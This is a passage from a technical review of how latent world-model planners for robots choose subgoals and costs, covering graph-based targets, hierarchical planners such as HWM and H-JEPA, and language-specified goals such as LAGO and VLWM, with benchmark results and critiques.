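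Joins must connect states that the robot can move between. Sakib and colleagues checked all 994,834 joins in the PointMaze-Medium graph and found none that crossed a wall. A sparser graph is riskier because a node's nearest neighbours may be far away. In a rival method's graph, built from 5,000 frames of the larger maze, about 10% of the joins were longer than nearly all real five-step moves. Similar images can also come from states that differ in important ways. A single frame of PointMaze doesn't show the ball's velocity, so a join may connect states in which the ball is rolling in opposite directions. Frequent replanning can correct some of these errors in a maze, but if the robot follows a false join while pushing a block, it may leave the block where no later target can recover it.

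The next target must be close enough for the planner to reach. In PointMaze-Medium, with a 50-step rollout, success was 89% for targets six moves ahead and 35% for targets twelve moves ahead. Lengthening the rollout to 75 steps raised success at twelve moves to 65%. Targets only two moves ahead gave 57% success, because the planner executed 25 steps at a time and made little progress with each plan.

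A nearby target doesn't help if the model can't predict how to reach it. Graph targets raised PLDM's success in TwoRoom from 50% to 97%, but left it at about 4% in PointMaze-Medium. On the cube task, they raised LeWorldModel's success from 19% to 39%, below the 53% that Sakib and colleagues measured for segment retrieval. In 15 of 40 failures with the maze settings, the arm never touched the cube.

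### When to learn a cost-to-go instead

A graph can also provide a cost-to-go without a trained network. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) scores each predicted ending by the length of its shortest path to the goal through a graph that links similar frames. At the farthest goals tested, this raised success from 27% to 95% in TwoRoom and from 81% to 100% in Reacher. But the graph ignores the order of the frames, so it may link two frames when no action leads from one to the other. On Push-T with goals 150 steps away, Sakib and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues each measured only 11% success with this cost.

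A learned cost is the better choice when the scene changes between recording and use. If someone moves the door, the graph still leads to its old position, whereas the adapter that Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained still ranked most positions correctly. A learned cost may also be better when the recordings contain no close match for the current state or the goal, since a network can interpolate between states while a graph is limited to its existing nodes.

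A nearer target can also work better when image distance gives too much weight to the wrong part of the scene. On the six Meta-World tasks, Sakib and colleagues trained a cost on states that the planner had visited. The cost measures the hand's distance to the object before contact and the object's distance to its goal afterwards. It raised success from 0% to 68% with exact predictions, but success fell back almost to zero with the learned model's predictions. Using this cost therefore makes sense only if the model predicts contact accurately.

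For long routes through a fixed and well-recorded scene, the graph is the easier option to try first. Building it for PointMaze-Medium took 51 seconds. The value networks that Sakib and colleagues trained for the same maze gave nearly the same distance for most pairs of states, but they were trained only briefly. The graph can hurt performance when the goal is already within reach. On Push-T with goals 25 steps away, using the graph with the maze settings lowered success from 89% to 82%.

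## Passing subgoals between levels of a hierarchical planner

A hierarchical planner computes a nearer target instead of choosing one from recordings, which may not contain a suitable one. Its slow world model predicts in long steps toward the goal, and its fast one predicts in short steps. The slow model's first predicted embedding becomes the fast model's target, or subgoal. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) describes such a planner, HWM, built on V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and PLDM.

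### Two models and two costs

HWM's fast model, F₁, is an ordinary predictor that takes basic actions. Its slow model, F₂, takes macro-actions, short vectors that each stand for a whole sequence of basic actions, and predicts the embedding at the end of that sequence. Both models use the same encoder, so their predictions lie in the same latent space. One planning cycle goes as follows:

1. Encode the current image as z₁ and the goal image as z_g.
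2. Search for the macro-actions l₁, …, l_H that minimise C₂ = ‖z_g − F₂(l₁, …, l_H; z₁)‖₁.
3. Take the slow model's prediction after the first of these macro-actions as the subgoal, z̃₁.
4. Search for the basic actions a₁, …, a_h that minimise C₁ = ‖z̃₁ − F₁(a₁, …, a_h; z₁)‖₁.
5. Execute the beginning of this action sequence, take a new image and return to step 1.

Both costs are still embedding distances, but each is used for an easier task than the cost of a single-level (flat) planner. C₂ scores only the end of a long rollout, so the gripper can first move away from a cup's destination to fetch the cup. C₁ compares the ends of its rollouts with a nearby state, and embedding distance is most reliable between nearby states.

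The goal appears only in C₂. If the slow model predicts a poor subgoal, the fast planner still lowers C₁ by reaching it, and only replanning can correct the mistake. On the robot arm, both levels replan after every action.

The slow model also needs only one prediction to forecast two seconds of robot video, while the fast model has to chain up to 16. On held-out recordings, the fast model was more accurate up to about one second ahead and the slow model beyond about 1.5 seconds.

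### Learning and bounding macro-actions

For the robot arm, HWM trains on recorded segments of up to four seconds, with three frames marked in each: the start, the end and one chosen at random between them. A network called the action encoder compresses the actions between two marked frames into a macro-action of four numbers. F₂ predicts the next marked frame's embedding from the current embedding and this macro-action. A single prediction loss trains both networks without labels such as "reach" or "lift", so the macro-action comes to contain whatever helps predict the next embedding.

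With this compression, the planner chooses four numbers for one macro-action instead of 112 for sixteen basic actions of seven numbers each. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compares learned macro-actions with joining the basic actions into one long vector, in mazes with layouts not seen in training. Learned macro-actions succeeded 95% of the time at medium distances and 83% at the longest, compared with 52% and 37% for the joined vectors. On the robot arm, describing each segment by the gripper's net movement instead produced plans that agreed less well with an expert's. Net movement is the same whether the gripper travels in a straight line or dips to pick something up on the way.

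Unlike a robot's basic actions, whose range is in its manual, learned macro-actions have no known range. HWM therefore keeps the last 4,096 macro-actions that its encoder produced in training. CEM starts from their mean and standard deviation in each coordinate and clips every sample to between their 2nd and 98th percentiles. Because CEM clips each coordinate separately, a sample can still combine values that never occurred together in the recordings.

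### HWM on a robot arm and in simulation

The team tested HWM on a Franka arm with ten pairs of start and goal images for a cup, the same ten for a box, and seven drawer tasks, running each five times. The flat V-JEPA 2-AC planner used the same architecture and training data as HWM's fast model. Two of the other policies, π0-FAST-DROID and π0.5-DROID, take goals in words and had between 50 and 100 trials per object.

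| Planner or policy | Goal | Cup | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat V-JEPA 2-AC | Image | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 10 of 35 |
| HWM | Image | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 25 of 35 |
| Octo | Image | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π0-FAST-DROID | Words | 52% | 18% | Not tested |
| π0.5-DROID | Words | 68% | 36% | Not tested |

HWM succeeded in 70% of its 50 cup trials and the flat planner in none, but the trials were not independent. HWM attempted each of ten tasks five times, succeeding every time on six tasks and failing every time on two. Its success rate therefore depends mostly on which ten tasks the team chose, so the published 95% interval of 55% to 82% is probably too narrow.

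When given a hand-made image of the gripper at the grasp point, much like the subgoal images that Assran and colleagues had supplied, the flat planner succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. The fast model could therefore predict grasping and carrying well enough, and the planner had failed earlier because it aimed only at the final image. HWM also reached 80% with the hand-made image, which was only 10 percentage points higher than with its own subgoals for the cup and 20 points higher for the box.

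The comparison with the language-driven policies is harder to interpret. These policies had an additional wrist camera and far more training data, but the scene was new to them, and their results depended on the wording of the instructions. "Platform" and "shelf" did not work, so the team put a plate at the destination and told the policies to put the cup on it. On the cup task, π0.5-DROID and HWM did about equally well. The drawer results are missing because Octo had destroyed the drawer.

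On Push-T, HWM's advantage over flat DINO-WM grew with distance:

| Steps between start and goal | Flat DINO-WM | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 55% | 78% |
| 75 | 17% | 61% |

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* gives no trial count for these results. At 75 steps, the flat planner made 15 predictions of five steps each, which was long enough to reach the goal, so a short rollout can't explain its failures. Model size doesn't explain them either, because a flat model with slightly more weights than the whole hierarchy reached only 15%. Accumulated prediction error and the size of the search are the more likely causes.

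At the longest distances in the mazes, HWM succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 44% for the flat planner. However, what appears to be the same flat planner scored 63% in the paper's test of model size, so the gain may be closer to 20 points than 39.

### A separate latent space for each level

In HWM, a subgoal is a full embedding in the fast model's space, so it specifies every detail that the encoder records. For a walking robot, that includes the position of each leg many steps ahead. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) gives each level its own latent space. The level-2 encoder, E₂, takes level-1 embeddings as input, and a level-3 encoder takes level-2 embeddings. Each level predicts twice as far per step as the one below it, and all levels learn together.

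This creates a problem of comparison, because the subgoal and the lower level's forecast no longer lie in the same space. H-JEPA solves it by passing the forecast through the upper encoder, which lifts it into the upper space. If a step of the upper model spans s steps of the lower one, the lower level minimises

C₁ = ‖E₂(ẑ_s) − ẑ′₁‖₂²,

where ẑ_s is its own forecast after s steps and ẑ′₁ is the first embedding in the upper level's plan.

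Suppose a lower-level embedding has two numbers, the robot's position and the pose of its legs, and the upper encoder keeps only the position. The upper level sets position 6 as the subgoal. One plan ends at position 6 with pose 3, and another ends at position 4 with pose 0. After lifting, their squared-distance costs are 0 and 4, so the planner picks the first plan. If both levels share an embedding space, the subgoal must also include a pose. If the slow model happens to predict pose 0, the costs become 9 and 4, and the planner picks the second plan, which stops short of position 6.

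Zhang and colleagues found that the learned encoders do something like this when the scene contains both fast and slow motion. In AntMaze, small readout networks recovered the robot's position about equally well at every level, but its body pose less accurately at each higher level. The pose changes too quickly to predict over a long stride, so training on the prediction loss tends to remove it from the upper encoder's output. In Push-T and the cube task, where everything moves at similar speeds, the upper levels discarded little information.

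Zhang and colleagues tested planners with up to four levels on 50 tasks per environment, with three training runs. In AntMaze, the success rate rose from 18.0% with flat LeWorldModel to 39.3% with two levels and 73.3% with three, then fell to 63.3% with four. The three-level planner also used less computation than the flat one.

This gain has two possible sources: the more abstract cost and the division of the task into shorter stretches. To isolate the cost, they planned with level 1 alone and used an upper encoder only to measure the distance to the goal. This table shows the results for the three-level models beside a separately trained LeWorldModel:

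| Task | LeWorldModel, flat | Level 1 with level-2 cost | Level 1 with level-3 cost | Three-level planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18.0% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 73.3% |
| FourRoom | 40.7% | 65.3% | 71.3% | 96.0% |
| Cube | 32.0% | 28.0% | 14.0% | 60.0% |
| Push-T | 40.0% | 28.0% | 24.7% | 17.3% |

To isolate the effect of dividing the task, they built a version of HWM with the same data and settings, in which all levels share one space. In AntMaze, it succeeded slightly more than half as often as three-level H-JEPA. Shorter stretches alone raised success by roughly 20 points, an abstract cost alone by about 4, and the two together by 55. Each seems to make the other more useful, perhaps because a stretch ends at a location that the lower level can reach in any pose. In FourRoom, the abstract cost alone gave more than half of the gain, but the shared-space version did about as well as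 H-JEPA. On the cube task, the level-3 cost roughly halved the flat planner's success, so an abstract cost can also leave out information the task requires.

A better cost can achieve much of this without a hierarchy. In AntMaze, Yu and Ye's learned cost raised a flat planner from the same 18.0% to 58.7%, and on the cube task and Push-T it did slightly better than the best H-JEPA.

On Push-T, the planner succeeded in 45.3% of trials with two levels, 17.3% with three and 0.7% with four. Zhang and colleagues suspect a shortage of training data. A three-level model learns from clips of at least 61 steps and a four-level model from clips of at least 121, while Push-T episodes average only 125 steps. The three-level model therefore had 58% as many training clips as LeWorldModel, and the four-level model had 14%. The shared-space version also got worse at three levels, so separate spaces do not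 explain the decline. When level 1 of the three-level model aimed directly at the goal, it succeeded in 30.7% of trials, compared with 17.3% for the full planner, so the subgoals from the upper levels lowered its success rate.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. In a separate AntMaze experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the two levels of a planner on different recordings. The success rate was 67% when the lower level was trained on random exploration and the upper level on goal-directed walks, but 2% when the recordings were swapped. The lower level needs data on the effects of many kinds of actions, while the upper level needs examples of routes toward a goal.

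### Subgoals outside the recorded data

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tried to add HWM's upper level to LeWorldModel without retraining the original model. They call the result Hi-LeWM. It made planning worse at every distance they tested on Push-T:

| Steps between start and goal | Flat LeWorldModel | Hi-LeWM | Hi-LeWM with constrained search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94.0% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
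| 50 | 52.7% | 38.7% | 48.7% |
| 75 | 18.0% | 15.3% | 32.7% |

Each figure averages three runs of 50 episodes. Replacing the generated subgoals with embeddings of real future frames raised success at 50 steps to 73.3%. The lower level could follow good subgoals, so the problem was the generated subgoals.

They then compared the slow model's forecasts with the recordings. With macro-actions encoded from the recordings, its error was 0.081 for the first subgoal and 0.216 for the second, as error usually grows along a rollout. With macro-actions chosen by CEM, the error was 0.347 for the first and only 0.011 for the second. CEM had found macro-actions whose predicted final state matched the goal almost exactly, but whose predicted intermediate state was far from the recorded one. C₂ doesn't penalise this because it scores only the final state, but the lower level has to reach the intermediate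 state.

The plan's length matters for the same reason. With one macro-action, the subgoal is also the plan's final state, so C₂ scores it directly. With goals 25 steps away and all other settings equal, Hi-LeWM reached 89.3% with one macro-action and 28.0% with two.

Their remedy is to encode macro-action sequences from the training recordings and let CEM sample only small variations of them. This produced the gains in the table's last column. At 50 steps, success rose further to 64.0% when the planner searched for its subgoals only once, at the start, and then followed them on a fixed schedule. At 75 steps, the same procedure gave only 22.0%, since it can't correct a plan that has gone wrong. Caselli and colleagues report the best result from several planner settings. At the two longer distances, they tried eight settings for each Hi-LeWM version but only three for the flat planner. The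 extra settings favour the hierarchy somewhat, but hardly enough to explain gains of 11 and 15 points.

HWM's success with a similar search may be due to its smaller macro-actions. They have four numbers on the robot arm, while Hi-LeWM's have 32, and a larger space contains many more combinations that no recording produced. Caselli and colleagues also tried restricting macro-actions to a fixed set of 128 learned codes. In their single-run comparison, this raised success at 75 steps from 20% to 34% but made little difference at 50 steps.

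Shaping the macro-action space during training can also keep the search near the data. In *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) train a two-level planner called Dual-WM with a penalty that pushes the encoded macro-actions toward a standard Gaussian distribution. CEM can then draw its candidates from that distribution and mostly get vectors like those the slow model was trained on.

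In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, Xiang and Liu (2026) replace the upper search with a small trained network that takes the current embedding, the goal embedding and the number of steps left. The network outputs a vector in place of an encoded macro-action, and the frozen slow model turns this vector into a subgoal. For training, they cut segments from recordings and treat the last frame of each as the goal. The loss penalises differences between predicted and recorded states throughout the segment, with extra weight on the end. This addresses the weakness in C₂ because the loss includes intermediate states.

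The table gives success on 50 tasks per environment. The first two planners use the same frozen world model, which has one latent space.

| Task | HWM with search | HWM with the learned network | Two-level H-JEPA with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 51.3% | 70.4% | 46.7% |
| Push-T | 48.7% | 48.7% | 40.7% |
| FourRoom | 72.0% | 100.0% | 78.7% |
| AntMaze | 35.3% | 71.1% | 37.3% |

In AntMaze, two levels in a shared latent space came close to the 73.3% of three-level H-JEPA, although the two tests differed in some settings. Much of the shared-space planner's weakness there therefore came from its upper-level search and cost rather than from expressing subgoals in a shared space instead of separate ones.

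On the cube task, a version of the network that had to output ordinary four-number macro-actions reached 73.3%, while search over the same four numbers reached 48.0%, so the macro-actions themselves were not the obstacle. Skipping the search also made whole evaluations between 1.28 and 4.39 times as fast. However, the upper level now works like a policy. Its subgoals reflect what the recorded trajectories did on the way to similar goals, so it may adapt less well than a search to goals unlike those in the recordings.

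### Subgoals that the lower level cannot reach

A realistic subgoal on a good route can still be useless to the fast, lower-level planner. If reaching it requires a detour, that planner faces a smaller version of the trap that the hierarchy was meant to remove.

The size of the macro-action affects the subgoals. In HWM's robot-arm tasks, macro-actions with fewer than four numbers could not express a workable plan. With many more than four, the plans were usually valid, but their subgoals often needed movements that first led away from the target. Four numbers worked best, apparently because such a small code favours subgoals that the arm can reach directly. The number of steps each macro-action covers also matters. In the mazes, success at the longest distances was 50% with 6 steps, 78% with 12 and 75% with 14.

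*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ID-WM, a planner that limits the distance to each subgoal by design. Its upper level is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples. Given the current state and a noise vector, it generates a state that, judging by the recordings, is reachable within a fixed number of steps, Δ. Different noise vectors give different states, so the planner can search over noise instead of macro-actions. It chains several such jumps and looks for the chain that ends nearest the goal. The fast model then finds the actions for each jump.

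The search can still push the noise to extreme values, for which the diffusion model may produce impossible jumps. ID-WM therefore adds a penalty to the upper cost:

C₂ = ‖ŝ_H − s_g‖₂ + α · mean[max(0, |nᵢ| − τ)ᵖ].

Here ŝ_H is the predicted end of the chain, s_g is the goal state, and nᵢ is one component of the noise. The constant α sets the weight of the penalty, and p sets how steeply it rises. A component adds no penalty until its size exceeds the threshold τ. For example, with τ = 2 and p = 2, a component of 1.5 adds 0 to the sum being averaged, and a component of 4 adds 4. The penalty applies to each component separately, so, like HWM's clipping, it doesn't rule out unusual combinations of ordinary values.

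In tests on a wall with a door, Push-T and mazes of four sizes, Zhou and colleagues report a 135% improvement over a single-level planner. This must be a relative gain (for example, a rise from 20% to 47%). They also report a 38.5% improvement over other methods, including trained policies and planners that generate whole trajectories by diffusion. However, the limit Δ does not guarantee that the fast planner can reach each subgoal. It describes how far the recorded behaviour got in Δ steps, while the fast planner has to navigate by embedding distance. If a block stands between two states that are Δ steps apart, the jump is possible but the fast planner may stall.

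### Detail lost in the subgoal

The more detail an upper level leaves out, the less precisely its subgoals can guide the last few centimetres of a movement. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* attributes most of HWM's failures on the robot arm to near misses and misjudged depth, and suggests that the slow model's coarse predictions lack the detail needed for grasping. The hand-made subgoal images raised success with the box from 60% to 80%, which fits this explanation. When the levels use separate latent spaces, the loss of detail is partly deliberate, and two states that differ only in a discarded detail get the same cost.

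Dual-WM deals with this by dropping subgoals near the end. Like H-JEPA, it has two latent spaces and compares forecasts with subgoals in the upper one. After a fixed number of rounds, it stops using the upper level and minimises the plain embedding distance to the goal in the lower space, where fine differences still count. H-JEPA also stops using its upper levels as an episode nears its end, but in AntMaze and FourRoom it still computes the goal cost in an upper space. The lost detail does no harm there because the tasks are about reaching a place.

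Zhao and colleagues tested Dual-WM on five tasks with goals 50 and 100 steps away, running 600 trials per task at each distance. Average success was 84.4% at 50 steps and 69.5% at 100, compared with 59.1% and 38.6% for LeWorldModel. On Push-T, where precision matters most, Dual-WM reached 86.2% and 41.3%, while HWM, the best rival planner on that task, reached 78% and 31%. Push-T remained the hardest of the five tasks at 100 steps. Dual-WM's gains reflect its whole design, including the Gaussian macro-actions and training on longer rollouts, so they don't show how much the final stage contributes.

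## Setting a goal in words

All the planners described so far, including the hierarchical ones that compute their own subgoals, need a picture of the goal. For many jobs, an instruction such as "put the cup in the box" would be easier to supply. Feng et al. and the H-JEPA paper both list language goals as future work.

### From a sentence to a cost

A planner needs a number for every predicted embedding. A sentence doesn't provide one, because it is a different kind of data and the planner can't subtract it from an embedding. The instruction also fits many end states. The cup may stand or lie in any corner of the box, and the arm may end up anywhere. If G is the set of embeddings of all acceptable end states, the cost that matches the instruction is

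C(ẑ_H) = min ‖ẑ_H − z‖₂², taken over all z in G.

This cost is zero for every acceptable ending, whereas a goal photograph reduces G to a single member. Nobody can list all of G, and researchers approximate this cost in four ways:

1. Score pictures against the sentence. A vision-language model rates how well each predicted ending fits "the cup is in the box".
2. Predict the goal's embedding. A network takes the current embedding and the instruction and outputs a goal embedding or a series of subgoals. The planner then uses embedding distance.
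3. Generate a goal image. An image-editing model draws the cup in the box on the current camera picture, and the encoder turns the result into z_g.
4. Write the states in words. The world model describes each outcome as text, and a language model scores the text against the goal.

### Scoring pictures against the sentence

A vision-language similarity model has an image encoder f and a text encoder g. Training brings the vectors of an image and its caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The planning cost is −cos(f(image), g(instruction)). In principle this suits an instruction with many acceptable endings, since every image that fits the instruction should have a low cost.

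A latent world model doesn't predict the pictures that f takes as input. To produce them, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, had the simulator execute each candidate sequence and draw the result. They tested PE-Core, a general-purpose model, and LIV, which was trained on robot recordings. They also fine-tuned a copy of LIV on expert runs of the test tasks.

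One test environment was OGBench Scene, where a simulated arm operates a drawer and a window and moves a cube. The other was Kingdom, a grid world the researchers built, in which a knight must reach a place such as the tile to the left of the dragon. The layout changes every episode, and stepping into water ends the run. The last row of the table is for LAGO, the researchers' own planner.

| Cost | Forecasts | Kingdom, goal 6 steps away | OGBench Scene |
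|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core | Exact | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| LIV | Exact | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| LIV, trained further | Exact | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| LAGO | Learned | 97.0% | 55.3% |

Bad forecasts can't explain the low scores in the first three rows. In Kingdom, the planner could also reach the goal within its ten-step rollout, so a cost that only recognised the finished state might have been enough. A likely reason for the failures is that captions seldom record small differences in position, while CEM has to rank hundreds of endings that differ only slightly. Further training helped a great deal, and in OGBench Scene it brought LIV so close to LAGO that the remaining gap could be due to chance.

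Larger models may judge progress better, but they are slow. Robo-Dopamine, a generative model that estimates progress from images and an instruction, took 451 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.7 for LIV. LAGO's search scores 3,000 rollouts per plan. Rating even one image per rollout in sequence would take Robo-Dopamine more than 22 minutes, so Barbeau and colleagues didn't plan with it.

### Aligning JEPA embeddings with text

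The planner could take a goal in words instead of pictures if a text encoder shared a space with the world model's predicted embeddings. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. A frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder turns a video into embeddings. A predictor takes these and a written question and outputs a vector of 1,536 numbers, which should match the embedding of the correct answer. The text encoder that embeds the answers is trained together with the predictor.

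Predicting an embedding makes it easier to accept different wordings of a correct answer. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" both correctly describe what happens when a light switch goes down. They share no words, but the text encoder can place them close together. A planner given a goal in words also needs to allow for different wordings of that goal.

A planner could use such a model by first forecasting V-JEPA 2 embeddings with an action-conditioned predictor, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. VL-JEPA would then take the embeddings predicted for the end of the plan, along with the question "Where is the cup?", and predict an answer embedding. The cost would be the distance between that embedding and the embedding of "in the box". Both predictors would have to use the same V-JEPA 2 encoder, and VL-JEPA would have to work on predicted embeddings after being trained only on real ones, a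 mismatch that caused trouble for Singh's learned cost in TwoRoom.

The distances might also be too coarse for planning. Without training on the benchmarks' own data, VL-JEPA averaged 52.5% on eight video classification datasets, compared with 44.7% for the largest PE-Core model. Those datasets test whether a model can tell one activity from another, but a planner must also tell a cup just outside the box from one a little farther away, and the same short answer may describe both.

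Chen, Shukor and colleagues mention planning as a possible use, but their experiments deal with recognition, retrieval, question answering and the link between actions and changes in a scene. Several later systems combine a JEPA with language, but none of them scores a plan by its distance from a sentence in a text-aligned JEPA space. In *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (2026), the instruction guides a policy that proposes the first candidate actions, while the cost remains the distance to an encoded goal. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) and *JEPA-WAM* (2026) use JEPA predictions to train policies that turn images and instructions into actions. *WA-JEPA* (2026) improves a proposed plan by comparing predicted scenes with visual goals. *TrajPred* (2026) builds on VL-JEPA to recognise how surgical instruments interact with tissue.

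### LAGO

LAGO (latent goal prediction from language) translates the instruction into the world model's own latent space. Its encoder is the frozen DINOv2 network that DINO-WM also uses, and a pretrained text network turns the instruction into 768 numbers. A single predictor with two modes does the rest:

- Given the current embedding and an action, it forecasts the next embedding.
- Given the current embedding, an instruction and a completion value ρ between 0 and 1, it outputs the embedding expected after a fraction ρ of the remaining task.

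The first mode learns from 50,000 recorded steps, most of them random. The second learns from 10,000 expert runs that have instructions but no recorded actions. If a run has frames 0 to 20 and training starts from frame 4, then frame 12 is halfway to the end, so ρ is (12 − 4)/(20 − 4) = 0.5. Both modes use the same squared-error loss, so one training batch can mix the two kinds of data.

To plan, LAGO predicts five subgoals, at ρ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It predicts each one directly from the current embedding, so an error in one doesn't carry over to the next. CEM then searches for ten actions, and LAGO predicts new subgoals every time it replans. The cost of a rollout is

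J = Σₖ λᵏ · softminₕ MSE(ẑₕ, gₖ), with softminₕ dₕ = −τ log Σₕ exp(−dₕ/τ).

Here gₖ is the k-th subgoal, ẑₕ is the forecast after h steps, and MSE is the mean squared difference between them. When τ is very small, the soft minimum is almost exactly the smallest distance across all steps. A λ below 1 gives the nearer subgoals more weight.

Suppose one rollout passes a subgoal at distances 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, and another stays at distance 0.3 for three steps. With LAGO's setting of τ = 0.001, the costs are about 0.1 and 0.3, so the planner picks the first rollout, which gets closer to the subgoal. Summing the distances would give 1.1 and 0.9, so the planner would pick the second. In Kingdom, with goals ten steps away, the success rate was 80% at τ = 0.01, 10% at τ = 0.1 and 0% with the plain sum. Barbeau and colleagues explain that a sum pulls every step toward every subgoal, which favours straight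 lines, while the safe routes in Kingdom bend around water.

The number of subgoals matters just as much. In the same setting, LAGO succeeded in none of the trials with one subgoal (the predicted final state), in 40% with three, and in 78% with five. A final state predicted from words can therefore be as poor a target as a photograph of a distant goal.

The next table compares LAGO with planners given a goal image and with an imitation policy that maps the current image and the instruction directly to actions. The first column gives the best result from DINO-WM, LeWorldModel, HWM and a DINO-WM variant trained to straighten latent trajectories. The "true subgoals" are evenly spaced images along the shortest route. Distances are in steps, except for the cube, where they are the sum of the hand's distance to the cube and the cube's distance to its target, in simulator units.

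| Task and distance | Best with a goal image | Imitation policy | LAGO | LAGO with true subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TwoRoom, 200 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kingdom, 6 | 78% | 56% | 97% | 100% |
| Kingdom, 10 | 15% | 30% | 84% | 98% |
| Kingdom, 18 | 0% | 1% | 8% | 39% |
| Cube, 0.12 | 43% | 35% | 60% | 74% |
| Cube, 0.4 | 0% | 40% | 11% | 20% |

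Most of LAGO's advantage comes from having subgoals, so these results don't show that a sentence is a better goal than a photograph. LAGO had subgoals learned from expert runs, while all the image planners except HWM planned directly toward goals that were often beyond their ten-step rollouts. When DINO-WM was given the true subgoals and LAGO's cost, it solved every TwoRoom trial and 88% of the ten-step Kingdom trials. LAGO's own contribution is deriving the subgoals from an instruction, which works perfectly in TwoRoom but less and less well over long routes in Kingdom.

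The imitation policy is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same expert runs and takes the same instructions. LAGO did much better in Kingdom, where it can predict that a step will lead into water, but the policy did better when the cube had to travel far, probably because grasping is hard to predict. The planners did poorly there even though a hand-written rule closed the gripper whenever it was near the cube.

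Most of these tasks avoid the problem of many acceptable endings. The instructions for TwoRoom and the cube give coordinates, as in "move the cube to position [x, y]", and those for Kingdom usually single out one tile. "Put the cup in the box" would be harder, because a network trained with squared error learns to predict the average of the endings it has seen. If half the expert runs leave the cup at the left end of the box and half at the right, the predicted goal blends the two embeddings and may match neither scene. A model that samples one ending at a time, as ID-WM's diffusion model does for its subgoals, would avoid this.

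Barbeau and colleagues also tested LAGO on unfamiliar wording, using 18 household instructions from the robot benchmark LIBERO-90. For each of 289 rewordings, LAGO predicted the final embedding, and they checked whether the correct end state was closer to that prediction than the other candidates from the same scene. There were about nine candidates each time, and guessing would be right 12% of the time. LAGO was always right with the original wording, but its accuracy fell to 93.4% for the mildest changes and 56.9% for the largest, such as "lift the espresso pot and rest it on the burner" for putting a moka pot on a stove.

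Adding 310,000 captioned video clips with no recorded actions raised average accuracy from 79.2% to 89.7%, and a model four times larger reached 94.6%. Predicting goals separately from motion therefore has a practical advantage, because video of people or robots doing things is far easier to collect than video with recorded actions. However, the test involved no planning, and picking the right end state out of nine is easier than guiding an arm to it.

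### Generating a picture of the goal

An image generator can also produce a picture of one acceptable ending, without changes to the rest of the planner. A person can look at the picture and reject it before the robot moves, which isn't possible with a predicted embedding. In the earlier work that Barbeau and colleagues review, image-editing models produced subgoal pictures and video models produced whole trajectories. A separate network then inferred the actions between one frame and the next.

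Barbeau and colleagues object that these generators are large and slow, and that their pictures aren't connected to the space in which the world model makes predictions. A latent planner can encode the picture, but any mistakes in it become part of the goal. For example, if the editor also moves a plate or changes the lighting, those changes affect the embedding distance. The editor may also draw the cup in a position that the gripper can't achieve. Comparing generated images with predicted embeddings as goals, using the same world model and search, would show how much these errors matter.

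### States written in words

Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, avoid translating words into embeddings by using text for the states as well. Their Vision Language World Model (VLWM) has eight billion weights and takes a video of the current situation and a goal such as "cook tomato and eggs". It first writes an interpretation of the goal, describing the scene as it is and as it should be at the end. It then writes a plan that alternates between actions ("preheat the skillet on the stove") and their effects (the skillet goes from cold to hot). VLWM doesn't produce motor commands, so the plan is for a person or for a robot that already has the necessary skills.

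To make the training data, a captioning model described segments of 180,000 instructional and first-person videos. A language model turned the captions into goals, actions and state changes, and revised its drafts twice. This gave about 1.2 million example plans, and written reasoning problems provided another 1.1 million.

VLWM can write a single plan from start to finish, or it can search:

1. VLWM or another language model proposes several action sequences.
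2. VLWM writes the state changes that each would cause.
3. A critic, which is a separate language model with one billion weights, reads the goal, its interpretation and the predicted steps, and outputs a cost.
4. The planner keeps the plan with the lowest cost.

This critic measures how far a plan is from a stated goal, unlike the critic in LeCun's proposal, which predicts future values of a fixed intrinsic cost. It is needed because two sentences can describe the same state in different words, so counting shared words would be misleading.

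Nobody has to grade plans to train it. Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues take part of a plan extracted from a video and make three comparisons. Adding the real next steps should lower the cost, adding steps from an unrelated task should raise it, and shuffling the steps should raise it too. For a better version with cost C₊ and a worse one with cost C₋, the loss is

max(0, 1 + C₊ − C₋)² + 0.01 · (C₊² + C₋²).

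The published formula starts with a minus sign, evidently a misprint, because minimising it would reward wrong rankings. If the costs are 0.2 and 0.5, the order is right but the gap of 0.3 is less than 1, so the first term is still (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The second term keeps the costs from drifting far from zero. Existing datasets of preferred answers and of similar sentences supply more pairs.

In the main test of the critic, Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues added irrelevant steps to the end of a complete plan and checked whether the cost was lowest where the real plan ended. The critic found the right point in 96.9% of cases, compared with 67.3% for the best general text-similarity model, which is eight times larger. Written descriptions of how actions change the state evidently make progress easier to judge. Without them, accuracy dropped to 88.1%, and on one set of first-person kitchen videos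 it dropped from 90.1% to 64.0%.

This test closely resembles the critic's training, though, since both add steps from unrelated tasks. On plans from other sources, which list actions only, the critic's accuracy was 50.0%, about the same as the larger model's 49.3%. The training pairs also contain few subtle errors, such as a correct step with the wrong ingredient or one that leaves the pan too cold, which are harder to reject than a step from another recipe.

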